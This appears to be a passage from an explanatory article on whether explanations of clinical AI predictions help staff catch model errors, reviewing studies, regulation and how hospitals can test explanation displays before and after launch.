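Most published explanations have never been tested in this way. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a 2026 review of sepsis models, found 64 studies that reported an explanation, usually SHAP or a feature ranking. Few showed how the explanation would change what clinicians did or improve patients' outcomes.

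### Following a wrong prediction

The US trial used a systematically biased model to test whether explanations help staff reject bad predictions. The model's predictions alone lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points from their unaided level, and predictions with explanations lowered it by 9.1 points. The 95 per cent interval for the benefit of the explanations ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so they may have helped a little, but most of the harm remained.

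An explanation can also make people more likely to follow a model's mistakes. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared a bare prediction with persuasive or narrative explanations. Participants relied on the AI more when they saw an explanation, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Their accuracy did not improve, and the most persuasive version made them much slower.

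Clinicians may resist misleading explanations better than other people. According to DHInsights (2026), a study in *Nature Medicine* asked primary care doctors and members of the public to diagnose skin conditions from photographs. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the clinicians were harder to mislead but, like the public, did best when shown only the prediction. Explanations from a language model raised people's confidence even when the model was wrong, and people often found vague reasons more convincing than specific ones. Users also relied on the model more when they saw the explanation before forming their own opinion.

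Asking staff for their own judgement first is an easy precaution, but it isn't enough. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study for a working group of the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA. Eight clinicians first judged whether each of ten synthetic patients was at high risk of a heart attack, then saw a neural network's answer, its confidence and a list of factors from LIME.

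The clinicians' majority diagnosis differed from the network's for six patients, and the network was right about four of them. The clinicians changed their diagnosis to match the network's in five of the six cases, so at least one of those changes must have been wrong. Their accuracy improved overall, and all eight said that the explanations had made them more confident. No group saw the network's answer alone, so it is unclear whether the list, the stated confidence or the answer itself changed their minds.

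An earlier workshop in the same project showed why a list may not expose an error. The network wrongly classified one patient as high risk with 97 per cent confidence. The list gave an age above 75, atrial fibrillation, kidney disease and a past stroke, all sound medical reasons for concern. Many patients with good reasons for a high risk never have the event, and their lists look like those of the patients who do.

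A list is more useful for catching errors in the inputs. A doctor who sees "temperature 98" at the top can tell that someone entered Fahrenheit in a Celsius field. The image experiments and the heart-attack pilot did not test such errors, so their results may understate how much a list with links to the record can help.

### Explanation or validation

These results bear on a dispute over whether hospitals should insist on explanations at all. Some ethicists argue that they should not, because doctors already follow clinical guidelines without tracing every recommendation to its source and treat conditions whose cause is unknown. On this view, hospitals need good evidence that the tool works and a clinician who remains free to disagree with it. An explanation looks like a poor substitute for testing when it adds little accuracy and can strengthen belief in a wrong answer.

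The asthma weight in the pneumonia models is the best argument for models that people can read. More testing at the same hospitals would only have confirmed the weight, because the pattern in their records was real. People noticed the danger because they could read one of the models. A trial of the model in use might also have revealed it, but only after patients had come to harm.

That reply supports a global explanation, which experts study before launch, much more than a list shown with every alarm. The regulators who worked with Alattal and colleagues made a similar distinction. They considered global explanations crucial for checking what a model relies on, and preferred a simple model when it performed about as well as a complex one. They showed little interest in explanations of individual decisions, and were concerned about whether clinicians could use them safely.

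A hospital should therefore use validation to decide whether to adopt a model, and a global explanation to look for faults that validation cannot find. A bedside list needs its own evidence. The strongest reason to add one is that it helps staff find wrong inputs and decide what to check in the patient, and a hospital can test both.

The law allows this approach. In the United States, some decision-support software is not regulated as a medical device if, among other conditions, professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration, which revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026, has treated urgent decisions as a poor fit for it because staff lack time for such a review. Showing a list of factors is not enough to exempt a deterioration alarm. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including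 many medical devices, to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The people who oversee these systems must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. The Act does not prescribe a type of explanation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these duties for medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028, so hospitals should check which date applies.

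### Testing before launch

The first test is whether staff understand the display. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) describes a useful format from a prostate cancer study, in which clinicians watched a short video about SHAP bar charts and then answered ten questions, such as which feature most affected the model's prediction for this patient and which ones raised its prediction of survival.

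A ward should add questions about the likely misreadings, such as whether deleting the comments would make this patient safer and whom the patient is being compared with. If a quarter of the nurses get one of these wrong, the hospital should change the display before testing anything else.

The next test measures decisions. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists measures researchers have used, including decision time, agreement with the AI, and the number of times an explanation led someone to a right or wrong decision. The last measure is the most informative. Agreement alone is a bad measure because following a wrong prediction counts as a success.

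Suppose 40 nurses and doctors each judge 20 past cases that the model never trained on. They see ten with the risk alone and ten with the risk and the list, in random order, and different people see each case in each format. The analyst deliberately includes five cases in which the model was wrong. That makes 400 judgements for each format, 100 of them on wrong predictions. The results might be:

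| | Risk alone | Risk and list |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the model when it was right | 80% | 86% |
| Followed the model when it was wrong | 40% | 58% |
| Followed the model overall | 70% | 79% |
| Made the correct decision | 75% | 75% |

With the list, agreement rose from 70 to 79 per cent, but accuracy did not change, because the extra correct decisions and the extra mistakes cancelled out. A hospital that measured only agreement would still call the list a success.

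They cancelled out only because the model was wrong in a quarter of the test cases. The proportion is different among alarms in actual use. If the network raises 300 alarms and 96 of those patients deteriorate, 68 per cent of its alarms are false. At the rates in the table, staff would respond correctly to 66 per cent of alarms with the risk alone and 56 per cent with the list. Whether that difference matters depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. An unnecessary visit takes a few minutes, but a patient may die if staff ignore a true alarm, so the hospital should report the two kinds of error separately.

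The test should also include a few cases with faulty inputs, such as a temperature in the wrong unit, to see whether the list helps staff notice them. It should record how long each decision takes. It is worth asking staff about trust last, and only if accuracy is measured too, since more trust in a wrong prediction is harmful.

Even a test of this size is imprecise. The 18-point increase in following wrong predictions has a 95 per cent interval of about 4 to 32 points if all the judgements are treated as independent. The true interval is wider because each person makes 20 judgements, and judgements by the same person are not independent. The analyst can calculate it by resampling whole participants instead of single judgements.

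### Testing after launch

Staff behave differently on a busy night than in a test, so the hospital should also compare the two formats during normal work. The simplest fair method is to show the risk on every ward but add the list only on some, chosen at random. Wards that begin without the list can get it later. If the hospital launches the model and the list everywhere on the same day, it won't be able to separate their effects.

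Patient outcomes are the most important measure but the hardest to use. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the deterioration rate from 6 to 5 per cent, the hospital would need about 8,000 admissions in each group. It would need still more because patients on the same ward tend to resemble one another. Most hospitals will have to rely mainly on what staff do after an alarm, such as how soon someone examines the patient and whether treatment changes.

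Surveys can also show how staff respond to alerts. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes one in which 180 nurses and 107 other clinicians assessed 362 sepsis alerts. Thirty per cent of the nurses reported a change in how they managed the patient, compared with only 9 per cent of the other clinicians. A survey that combined the two groups would have missed that difference. Because the survey doesn't show whether the changes were right, someone also has to review a sample of records.

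The most useful records to review are those where staff and the model disagreed. For each, a reviewer can note who was right, whether the list pointed to a wrong input, and whether anybody opened the link. If almost nobody opens the links, staff are not using the list to check the data.

An explanation can also change the data the model uses. Once nurses know that comments on oxygen readings raise the estimate, some may write more of them to get a doctor's attention, and others may write fewer to avoid alarms. Either would change the relationship between comments and risk that the model learned from past patients. The hospital should track the average number of comments before and after launch and check calibration every few months. If the average rises by half while patients are no sicker, the developers need to retrain the model or remove the feature.

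Before launch, the hospital should write down what result would make it withdraw the list. One reasonable rule is to go back to showing the risk alone if, with the list, staff act on more false alarms and do not catch more true deteriorations or faulty inputs.
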